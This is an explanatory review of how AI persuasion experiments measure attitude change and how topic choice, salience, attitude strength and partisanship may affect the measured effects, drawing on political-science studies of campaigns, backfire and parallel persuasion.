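# How topic choice and the strength of prior attitudes affect measured AI persuasion

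## What an AI persuasion experiment measures, and what can differ between topics

Research on AI persuasion measures how far people change their minds after an AI system argues with them. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and hold a conversation. The arguments are often political, because one such program can talk to millions of voters at once. Researchers choose the topic the AI argues about. If one team picks abortion and another picks the licensing of electric scooters, they may reach different conclusions about how persuasive the AI is.

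### One experiment, step by step

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once. Their procedure is a good example of the standard design.

A computer randomly assigned each person one political issue. The person rated their agreement with a few statements about it, from 0 to 100, and briefly explained their answer in writing. People in the treatment group then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of an issue stance, which is a specific position on the issue (for example, that the US minimum wage should rise to 15 dollars). The conversation could last up to ten turns. People could leave after two and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Then they rated the same statements again. A control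 group also gave both sets of ratings, but had no persuasive conversation in between.

The persuasion effect is the difference in average attitude, after treatment, between people assigned to the persuasive conversation and people assigned to no conversation. Random assignment makes the two groups nearly alike at the start if there are enough participants, so a clear difference at the end can be attributed to the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for each person's initial attitude rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

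Some studies report a simpler measure, the pre-post shift, which is the change in the same people's attitude from before to after a message, without comparison to a control group. An invented experiment on the 15-dollar minimum wage shows how the two measures can differ.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| No persuasive conversation | 50 | 53 | +3 |

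The pre-post shift is 10 points, but the persuasion effect is 7 points (60 minus 53) because the people who heard no argument also drifted upwards.

Ratings can drift without any persuasion, partly because answering questions about an issue can make people think about it. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, describe experiments in which people interviewed twice on the same topic were less likely to report having no opinion the second time. Ratings are also noisy, which matters most when a study looks only at people who began as opponents. Some of them gave a low first rating out of carelessness or a passing mood, and their next rating will tend to be higher whatever anyone tells them. Suppose opponents in the control group go from 25 to 30 and opponents who talked with the chatbot go from 25 to 41. The chatbot group's pre-post shift is 16 points, but the persuasion effect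 is only 11. Drift can also lower ratings, in which case the pre-post shift understates the AI's effect.

In the real experiments, the persuasion effect was 8.62 points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.76 points for the March 2025 version. Across nearly all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the effect averaged 9.4 points, but it averaged 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance, since people who already agree have less room to move. The researchers measured these effects minutes after the conversation. When they followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

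### Points and standard deviations

Researchers usually call one step on a scale from 0 to 100 a percentage point. The name is a little misleading, since an effect of 10 percentage points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The average rises by 10 if everyone moves 10 points, or if one person in five moves 50 points and the rest don't move.

Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, write a 200-word persuasive message, which moved readers by 6.9 points. Conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more, an increase of 52%. Readers may think the difference is larger if a headline reports only the 52%.

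Other researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, such as 1 to 7 and 0 to 100. When the comparison is between topics, however, this conversion can make a divisive issue look much harder to shift than another issue, even if people moved equally far on both. Suppose people move 7 points on each of two issues. On the first, most people sit near the middle and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the effect is 0.35 standard deviations. The second splits people into two distant camps and has a standard deviation of 35 points, so the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

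A shift of the same size may also matter more in some parts of the scale than in others. In their review *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) describe a study of US congressional elections. People rated real candidates from 1 to 9 and reported a few weeks later how they had voted. The chance of voting for a candidate rose steeply between ratings of 4 and 6, where dislike turns into liking, and changed little towards either end. If policy attitudes work in the same way, a 10-point shift from 45 to 55 could affect behaviour more than one from 80 to 90.

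### How topics differ

Salience is the amount of attention an issue gets from the public, the media and politicians. In many countries, immigration is much more salient than scooter licensing. Salience also changes over time, so vaccination would not have been equally salient in an experiment run in 2018 and a replication run in 2021.

When salience is low, some participants will have no opinion before the survey but may still give a number when asked for one. Howe and Krosnick report an experiment on an environmental clean-up plan in which more people admitted to having no opinion when they wrote their answer privately and put it in a sealed ballot box than when they told an interviewer aloud. An AI that moves such people from 50 to 65 has arguably given them an opinion rather than changed one, and the 0–100 scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

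A polarized issue is one on which supporters of rival parties hold clearly different views. Many salient issues are polarized, but a natural disaster can fill the news for weeks without dividing the parties' supporters. Supporters can also be far apart on an issue that gets little coverage, such as a point of labour law. Polarization also differs from the political balance of a set of topics. Hackenburg and colleagues balanced their topics between liberal and conservative stances so that the chatbots would not argue mostly for one side's causes. A set balanced in this way could still consist entirely of polarized issues or include none.

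Topics also differ in how much people already know about them. This could matter a good deal for AI, because facts seem to account for much of chatbots' persuasiveness. In the British experiments, chatbots instructed to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.34 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. On a topic where people have already met most of the facts, the AI may have little to add. Social scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment. It may not match a topic's salience exactly, since people can hear about inflation every day and still not know what a central bank does about it.

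The last difference is the average starting position, which depends on the stance as well as the topic. Raising the minimum wage slightly and abolishing it are stances on the same topic, but average support may start at 75 for the first and 15 for the second. If average support is already 90, persuasion can add at most 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore chose stances with moderate public support for the first ten in their project.

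### How people differ on one topic

Participants who discuss the same stance with the same chatbot start with different attitudes toward that stance. The most visible difference is extremity, or how far a rating lies from the midpoint of the scale. Ratings of 20 and 80 are equally extreme, since each is 30 points from the midpoint. Researchers can calculate extremity from the first rating, but they have to ask further questions to measure the other differences.

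Certainty is a person's confidence that their view is clear and correct. Personal importance is how much they care about it. Moral conviction is the belief that the matter is one of fundamental right and wrong. The 2025 study *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* used typical wordings to measure all three. Participants rated how much their position on same-sex marriage, gun control and capital punishment was "something you are certain about", "personally important to you", and connected to their beliefs about right and wrong, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

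A person can score high on one of these and low on another. An economist who has studied the minimum wage for twenty years may rate a proposed increase at 55 and be quite sure of that rating. Someone else may choose 100 without much thought and could easily be talked out of it. The mother of a diabetic child may care more about the price of insulin than about any other political issue and have no idea which policy would lower it.

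The insulin case also shows that personal importance differs from salience, since an issue can matter a great deal to one family without getting any news coverage. Many viewers may also not care about a story that leads the news every night. Still, importance and salience influence each other. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?*, a 2025 study of the words people use for stigmatized groups, notes that the attitudes of whole groups can strengthen as the political climate and public attention change.

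How extreme attitudes are and how much they differ by party can also vary separately. If one party's supporters average 60 on a stance and the other's average 40, the issue divides the parties even though the typical answer may be mild. If supporters of both parties average 95, attitudes are extreme but the parties don't differ.

Psychologists treat extremity, certainty, importance and moral conviction as aspects of attitude strength. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) uses Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty's 1995 definition of strength as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". Durable attitudes last and resist change, while impactful ones guide what people do and affect how they take in information, for instance by making them quick to find fault with opposing evidence.

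If a strong attitude is one that resists change, then "strong attitudes resist persuasion" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Conner and Norman avoid this problem by separating the features that define strength from the ratings that predict it. They list eleven predictors from earlier reviews, including the four above, knowledge, and ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. Researchers can then test whether any of these predicts resistance to a chatbot. For example, they can record people's certainty before the conversation and check afterwards whether the most certain moved least. This tests whether certainty is a moderator, something that makes a treatment effect larger or smaller.

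Each of the ratings tends to go with attitudes that last and guide behaviour. Howe and Krosnick, who reviewed the research on attitude strength in 2017, single out importance as an example in their later chapter on public opinion. They define it as the significance a person attaches to an attitude, and it is one of the reasons some policy opinions affect votes and others do not.

But a researcher cannot use one of these ratings as a stand-in for the rest, because they measure different things. Extremity is a property of the answer, knowledge is what a person remembers about the subject, and certainty and importance are beliefs that people hold about their own attitudes. Even two measures of the same property can disagree. According to Conner and Norman, people's own reports of their ambivalence correlate only modestly with more indirect measures of it. The midpoint of the scale is especially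 hard to interpret because, as Tormala and Rucker note, a neutral attitude may reflect indifference or ambivalence. A person who has never thought about nuclear power and one who has agonized over it for years could both answer 50.

*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, instead of always making the attitude firmer. If so, someone who is certain that their feelings are mixed might be more open to argument than someone whose feelings are mixed but who is less sure of them. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of how the field has changed since 1995, lists the assumption that virtually all persuasion techniques work better on weak attitudes as one of the older ideas now under revision.

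### Three points or twelve

If one study reports a persuasion effect of 3 points and another reports 12, some of the gap may come from the topic rather than the AI.

Differences in topic hardly affect comparisons between models within a single well-designed experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned issues at random, so each model in a given experiment argued about much the same mixture of them. Easier topics therefore could not explain why the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Two separate studies, however, would have different topics, and they may also differ in their participants, their instructions to the AI, the length of the conversations and whether they reported a pre-post shift.

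Someone would have to test the second study's AI on the first study's topic to find out how much of the gap comes from the AI and how much from the topic. If it scored 5 points there, the better AI would account for 2 of the 9 points, as measured on that topic, and the change of topic would account for the other 7. If it scored 11, the AI would account for 8 points and the topic for 1. Without that test, the published numbers fit both explanations equally well.

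Researchers interpret such numbers using one of three views. Some hold that firm attitudes and party loyalty resist persuasion, so any AI will persuade people less on a famous partisan dispute than on an obscure question. Others hold that people move by similar amounts regardless of topic or party, so the gap is more likely to come from the AI than from the topic. Still others argue that one topic cannot represent the rest, so a general claim about persuasion needs an experiment on many topics, regardless of which ones turn out to be hard to persuade people on.

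## The view that firm attitudes and party loyalty resist persuasion

Political scientists had reasons to expect the topic to affect persuasion long before chatbots could be tested. On this view, people are easy to persuade on an obscure question because they have no settled opinion to defend and no party position to follow. On a well-known partisan dispute, they have both and have already heard most of the arguments, so one more conversation changes little.

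### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, when random answers would have produced 10. If everyone either held a fixed view or answered at random, 13 matches would mean that six of the 20 had a fixed view and 14 were guessing, with half of the guessers matching by luck. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

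One question was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. The answers fitted this division into fixed views and guesses almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it. Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, so he looked separately at people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable.

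A person who is guessing has no opinion to defend against a chatbot. Many people had no view on housing and foreign aid even though politicians were fighting over them at the time, so an issue can be prominent in Washington without the public holding firm attitudes about it. Converse found that party loyalty changed far less between interviews than any policy opinion. His evidence therefore gives more reason to expect resistance on issues that people connect with their party than on issues in the news generally.

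### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller went further than Converse in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. When asked for an opinion, they put together an answer from whatever ideas come to mind first.

In Zaller's model, a message has to get through two steps to change an opinion. The person must receive it, which means coming across it and taking it in, and must then accept it. The chance of change is the product of the two:

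chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Attention to politics raises the first chance. It lowers the second if the message conflicts with the person's values or party loyalty, because attentive people are better at noticing the conflict. Suppose a campaign puts out an argument that goes against the party loyalties of three people, on an issue that gets some news coverage. With invented numbers, the model might work out like this:

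| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

People who pay little attention to politics would be easy to convince, but they rarely hear the argument. People who pay close attention nearly always hear it, but they recognize it as the other side's and dismiss it. People who pay moderate attention are the most likely to change their minds.

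In an AI persuasion experiment, researchers pay people to sit through the argument, so everyone's chance of receiving it is close to 100%. The three people's chances of changing their minds become 60%, 40% and 5%. The average rises from about 10% to 35%, and the person the campaign hardly ever reached is now the easiest to persuade.

The RAS ("receive, accept, sample") model also predicts a difference between topics. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model* that attention matters less when a message is intense and familiar, because even inattentive people then receive it and can see how it bears on their values. In the example, a famous issue might reduce the three chances of accepting to 10%, 8% and 5%, so an experiment would change about 8% of minds instead of 35%. On a brand-new issue, even the highly attentive person might not know which side the argument came from, and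 could also be easy to persuade.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested Zaller's model using interviews with 3,609 voters in the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States. Their results supported the receiving step, since 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. The results did not support the accepting step, because among voters who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no more likely to base their opinion of the agreement on their existing loyalties and values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hard-fought campaign, anyone who receives the parties' messages can connect them to their own values. If so, people still resist persuasion on a prominent issue, but Zaller was wrong about which people do.

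### Arguing back

Motivated reasoning is one account of how people reject an argument, a mental process that Zaller's model doesn't describe. In this account, people use their reasoning skills to defend a conclusion they already favour, often while trying to be fair. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for this in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The topics were affirmative action and gun control.

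On one topic, each student chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party. On the other topic, the student read four arguments on each side and rated their strength from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed and said they would have to explain the controversy to others. The students rated their own position before and after each task.

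Most students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, though those with the weakest attitudes showed little or no bias in their ratings. The most knowledgeable opponents of gun control chose an average of six of their eight arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party. Students who had strong attitudes or knew a lot about politics spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments than on arguments for their own side. In the second experiment, the students also wrote down their thoughts, and almost all their thoughts about opposing arguments attacked those arguments.

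Many students also ended up with more extreme positions, although they had read equal numbers of arguments for and against. After rating arguments about affirmative action, students with strong attitudes who had begun 10 points apart ended about 13 points apart on average. Among students with weak attitudes, the gap stayed at about 10. Strength here meant how strongly the students felt, which was only weakly correlated with how extreme their positions were (never above 0.2).

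This last result calls for caution because Taber and Lodge compared attitudes before and after reading, without a control group that read nothing. Later experiments have also mostly failed to find people moving away from an argument they dislike. The bias in how students judged the arguments is better supported, because it appeared in both experiments and on both topics. It may still be a poor guide to AI persuasion, because the students read printed arguments, which couldn't respond to their objections as a chatbot can.

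### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Field experiments test how real campaigns persuade real voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments from the United States, including nine they ran themselves. The campaigns tried to win votes with leaflets, phone calls, advertisements or home visits. Effects are measured in points of vote share, so a 3-point effect means that 3 more voters in 100 took the campaign's side, unlike a 3-point effect on an attitude scale.

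The 40 earlier studies gave these averages. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Election and timing | Average effect (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured straight away | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
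| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Close to a general election, campaigns persuade an estimated one in about 800 voters they contact. Effects were larger in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in ballot measures, where people vote on a policy. However, the intervals for primaries and early contact include zero, so the best-supported contrast is between general elections and ballot measures.

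Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels and timing. In a general election, most voters can tell from the label which candidate they will prefer, and by the last weeks they have learned whatever else they want to know. Ohio's 2016 Senate race fits this explanation well. Door-to-door canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the same voters again close to election day. Canvassing in the final weeks had no effect, even initially.

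A television campaign for Rick Perry, a candidate for governor, showed a similar pattern, with an early gain of about 5 points and no clear effect when the advertisements ran closer to the election. But the early gain faded within a week, many months before anyone voted. Forgetting could explain the fading as well as party loyalty could.

A comparison from North Carolina better isolates the effect of party labels. In 2016, canvassers left voters a leaflet about the governor's race and a state supreme court race that had no party labels. The leaflet moved support by 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and 0.07 in the governor's race. Kalla and Broockman would expect the larger effect in the race without labels, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

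One of the few clear successes in persuading voters near a general election came in Oregon in 2008. An abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then wrote to tell them that the state's Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. His party was well known, but many of these voters had not known his record on abortion. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 points.

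### Loyalty or old news

Campaigns may fail to persuade voters because voters are loyal to their party or because they already know what the campaign tells them. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tried to separate these two explanations during the 2020 US presidential race. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both had party labels, but voters knew much more about Trump, who was already president. If party loyalty were the whole explanation, messages about either man should have been about equally ineffective.

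In four survey experiments with 113,742 participants, messages about Biden persuaded people more than messages about Trump. Broockman and Kalla conclude that campaigns struggle partly because they tell voters little that is new, and not only because partisans are loyal. Participants were sure to see the messages, so the experiments can compare messages about the two candidates but don't show how many votes a real campaign would win.

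Broockman and Kalla call the informational explanation quasi-Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. In a simplified example, a voter's rating of a candidate is the average of everything they have heard about him. The voter has heard 4 things about Biden and 49 about Trump, and now learns something about each man that is 50 points worse than his current average. Biden's rating falls by 10 points (50 divided by 5) and Trump's by only 1 point (50 divided by 50), even though the voter treated both pieces of news the same way and showed no loyalty to either man.

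Earlier exposure to the arguments, called pretreatment, creates the same problem for experiments. In 2012 James Druckman and Thomas Leeper found that pretreatment could change an experiment's results. They ran one study in which they controlled the earlier exposure and another in which it had happened naturally.

Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 10 points the first time people hear it, and hearing it again adds nothing. If 90% of the participants in an experiment heard it last year and still hold the view it gave them, only the other 10% can move, so the measured effect is 1 point. If only 10% had heard it, the effect would be 9 points. A researcher who saw only the 1-point effect might conclude that people resist the argument, when it had already had its full effect on 90% of them.

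Better information won't help a chatbot much in a partisan contest if loyalty is what makes people resist persuasion. But if they resist because they have already heard the usual arguments, a chatbot that can find facts new to them could still move them, even in a presidential race. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people more when told to supply facts and evidence, which gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

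### What the view predicts for AI

If this view is right, a chatbot given the same instructions should move people most on an obscure policy, less on a well-known partisan one, and least on their choice of president shortly before they vote. Experiments on unfamiliar issues would then overstate what AI could do in a contested election. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) similarly argues that campaign experiments often take place when voters' partisan identities are not fully active, and so probably exaggerate what campaigns achieve.

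A result from a ballot measure could greatly overstate how much AI would persuade voters in a general election. Kalla and Broockman's average effect was about 25 times larger for ballot measures than for general elections. As a rough illustration, if AI followed the same ratio, a chatbot that moved the vote on a ballot measure by 10 points would move a general election by about 0.4 points. The ratio is very uncertain because the general election estimate is close to zero, and it is based on leaflets and doorstep visits rather than AI.

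Some AI researchers choose topics with this view in mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had their chatbot argue about universal basic income partly because few Americans were likely to have settled views on it.

The timing of a study also affects how much persuasion it finds. A study that runs a year before an election and measures attitudes minutes after the conversation combines two of the conditions in which campaigns also seem to persuade voters. To predict how well AI would persuade voters in the final weeks, researchers would have to run an experiment about that contest during those weeks and survey participants again on election day.

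### Weak messages and unread leaflets

The main weakness of this case is that campaigns may fail for reasons that have little to do with resistance. People throw leaflets away unread, and a dull leaflet may not persuade those who do read it. In Zaller's formula, the chance of change is close to zero if the chance of either receiving or accepting the message is close to zero. Paid participants in an AI experiment almost certainly receive the message, and a long conversation full of relevant facts may be much more persuasive than a leaflet.

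Kalla and Broockman's own field experiments partly address the concern that voters may not have received the message, because canvassers spoke to them face to face. Voters in the comparison group also answered the door but heard about something else, so people who were out or ignored the bell could not dilute the result. When the researchers combined the canvassing from the last two months before an election with earlier studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

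The autumn failure in Ohio was not simply due to unskilled canvassers either. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, and its canvassing in Ohio had worked in August.

This answers the point about missed exposure well but is less convincing about weak messages, because a script that tells voters something new about a candidate for mayor may tell them nothing new about a candidate for president. Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might find more persuasive messages. Their experiments also mostly measured the effect of a single contact, so small effects could add up over a whole campaign.

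Findings about elections also may not apply to issues. The near-zero effects come from choices between candidates with party labels, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about policies. Some of the ballot measures in Kalla and Broockman's collection were on subjects that deeply divide the parties, and the effects on them were no smaller than elsewhere. Campaigners moved the vote by 4.2 points on affirmative action and by 6.3 points on legal personhood for fetuses, although the second estimate is very imprecise. Defenders of the view can reply that ballot measures have no party labels next to "yes" and "no", but typical questions in AI persuasion experiments don't have them either.

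## The view that people move by similar amounts whatever the topic or their party

Supporters of rival parties can disagree sharply about a policy and still respond similarly to an argument about it. Researchers who hold this view expect a chatbot to move Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. If the effect also varies little between issues, measuring it on one issue gives a fair estimate for the others.

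### Parallel lines

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) makes the fullest case for this view, drawing on 23 survey experiments. Coppock, a political scientist, argues that information moves opposing groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. Suppose support for more immigration averages 70 among Democrats and 30 among Republicans, and an argument for it raises both by 5 points. Both parties have moved towards the argument but are still 40 points apart, so their attitudes form parallel lines on a graph.

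If Coppock is right, lasting disagreement doesn't show that people ignore evidence. He suspects that supporters of different parties keep disagreeing mainly because they hear different arguments and take cues from different politicians. His claim covers only facts and arguments, not such cues. A cue such as news that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats.

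Coppock separates a strong form of his hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He accepts that this is false, since a large enough experiment will sometimes find an effect of 3 points in one party and 5 in the other. But he thinks such differences rarely matter politically. In the weak form, no group moves away from the argument. In most of the book, he defends an intermediate claim, that groups move in the same direction by similar amounts.

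His opening example shows how loosely he uses "similar". He, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked one group to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, while a control group read nothing. Both groups then rated the idea from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

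Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the flat tax, which Coppock calls clear evidence of parallel persuasion. But Republicans moved about twice as far in both samples. The article named its author's party, which may explain part of the gap.

### The search for backfire

Backfire, or backlash, means moving away from a message. Research on motivated reasoning, including Taber and Lodge's, gave scholars reason to expect it. In the best-known early study, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students who supported or opposed it. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. However, all the students received this evidence, so nobody could tell what they would have reported after reading something else.

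*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) added the missing comparisons by randomly assigning people to see material for a policy, material against it, or a neutral or mixed alternative. In one experiment, nearly 700 online participants read two invented research reports modelled on the 1979 originals. In another, about 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. In a third, run within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, a national sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented study of gun laws.

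We can use their estimates to calculate how much the material separated the answers of people who saw only one side from those of people who saw only the other. A positive number means that people's answers shifted in the direction of the evidence they saw.

| Question | Gap among initial opponents | Gap among initial supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | 5 | 8 |
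| Preferred minimum wage (dollars) | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1–7) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Support for capital punishment (1–7) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime (1–7) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All the gaps are positive, which counts strongly against backfire. When Guess and Coppock estimated the effects of supporting and opposing material separately, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign. The sizes vary more. Opponents and supporters of capital punishment changed their beliefs about crime by almost the same amount, but supporters changed their view of the punishment about three times as much as opponents did. People can apparently learn the same thing from a report but differ in how much it affects the policy they want.

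An average can also hide people who moved away from the argument. If 80 people move 5 points towards an argument and 20 move 5 points away, the average effect is still 3 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their experiments can't rule this out.

Other researchers tested whether correcting a factual belief can backfire by strengthening it. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and concluded that none reliably triggered backfire. They deliberately included the kinds of polarized issues where they most expected it. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that their early results showed backfire on one of the first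 36 topics, the Iraqi weapons, but that it disappeared when the same correction was worded more simply.

Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, also failed to reproduce a later backfire result from Nyhan and Reifler. Nyhan himself now doubts that backfire accounts for much. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence* (2024), he refers readers to his article on why it does not explain how long political misperceptions last. Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu have since tried a harder test, using the issues each participant cares about most.

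The evidence against backfire is good, but it concerns the direction of attitude change, and researchers studying AI persuasion mostly need to know the amount. If a chatbot moved Democrats 12 points and Republicans 1 point toward its position, it would not have backfired with either party, even though the effects differed in size.

### Arguments against a party leader

If party loyalty makes arguments less persuasive, the effect should be strongest when people know their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 24 policy issues and 48 messages. They told some participants Donald Trump's or Joe Biden's position, and gave some of them arguments and evidence for the opposite position.

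To illustrate what they were looking for, suppose Republicans rate a policy at 50 on average. An argument for it raises the average to 55, and news that Trump opposes it lowers the average to 42. If people weigh the two separately, those who get both should average about 47, because the argument still adds 5 points. If loyalty makes them dismiss the argument, their average should stay near 42.

The results fitted the first pattern. Leaders' positions influenced people's attitudes but didn't make the arguments noticeably less persuasive. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes partisans as treating the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence, and reports that this held across a wide range of issues. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) confirmed the main results and found that they held under several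 further checks.

This test is much broader than one on a single policy, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore arguments once they know their party's position. But participants saw the leaders' positions without the talking points that politicians and partisan media normally supply. A voter who has heard a rebuttal every night for a month may respond differently from one who has just read that Trump is opposed.

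*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of persuading people during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had become a partisan issue. It reports ten experiments with 85,191 survey respondents. In October 2020, an endorsement from Trump reduced people's stated willingness to take a vaccine by 9 points on average, lowering it among Democrats but raising it among strong Republicans. Two years later, information about the coming winter and the benefits of a booster raised willingness to get one by more than 8 points, with similar effects across the parties.

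A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference between parties, so Baxter-King and colleagues checked whether their data could rule out party differences above a certain size. Even with a limit of 10 points, they could do so in only three of the five information experiments. A difference just under that limit would be larger than the booster message's average effect. They also count the parties' responses as parallel when a message moved nobody, since both parties then changed by the same amount.

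### Fifty-nine experiments in one election

The largest repeated test comes from the 2016 US presidential election. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the researchers randomly assigned people in a new sample to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates and reported how they intended to vote.

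The method stayed the same from week to week, so differences between results could not come from changes in the survey or in recruitment. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small for Republicans, Democrats and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in states with and without close races. When Coppock and colleagues showed the same advertisement in several weeks, its effect was about the same each time.

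The weekly results nevertheless looked very different. Some advertisements appeared to raise or lower a rating by half a point, but samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people produce swings like that by chance. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on ratings, readers would have seen one large success and three failures, which theorists could easily have attributed to the advertisements' tone or timing. Coppock and colleagues suspect that many supposed rules about when persuasion works began this way. Their point also applies to AI studies, where a 3-point result on one topic and an 8-point result on another may differ partly by luck.

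One result fits the loyalty view better. Among Democrats, advertisements that favoured their own party moved vote intention 2.7 points in the intended direction. Those that favoured Republicans moved it 2.3 points against the intended direction, although this estimate could be due to chance. Republicans showed no such pattern. So although Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts overall, the effect of an advertisement depended somewhat on which party it favoured.

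### What the view predicts for AI

If people move by similar amounts whatever the topic or their party, AI persuasion is easier to study. A sample with too many Democrats would still give a roughly correct estimate of how far Republicans move, and an experiment on universal basic income would be informative about persuasion on abortion.

Some early results for AI do not fully fit this view. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a 2025 study of short AI-written arguments, combined two experiments and found an effect about 5 points larger on the strongest Democrats than on the strongest Republicans. Messages written by people produced a similar gap of about 4 points, so the difference was not unique to AI. Effects were also larger among people who already supported the policy, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments found larger effects on people who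 initially disagreed.

Starting position mattered in both cases, but in opposite directions. These results fit poorly with both the view that effects are uniform and the view that opponents always resist most.

### Parallel on each issue, different between issues

Even if people in different parties move by similar amounts on a given topic, the amount can vary between topics. For example, a chatbot might move both parties 12 points on scooter licensing but only 3 points on abortion. A researcher who generalized from scooter licensing alone would overestimate the effect on abortion fourfold.

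Guess and Coppock's experiments may contain a real example of people moving more on one topic than another. Their minimum wage videos clearly changed opinions, while their gun control graphs had almost no effect on a combined measure of four gun policies, among either supporters or opponents. Guess and Coppock suggest that the national debate after the Orlando shooting made attitudes hard to move, which is close to what the loyalty view would predict for a prominent issue. But videos may be more persuasive than graphs, and the two experiments used different kinds of sample, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the topic alone.

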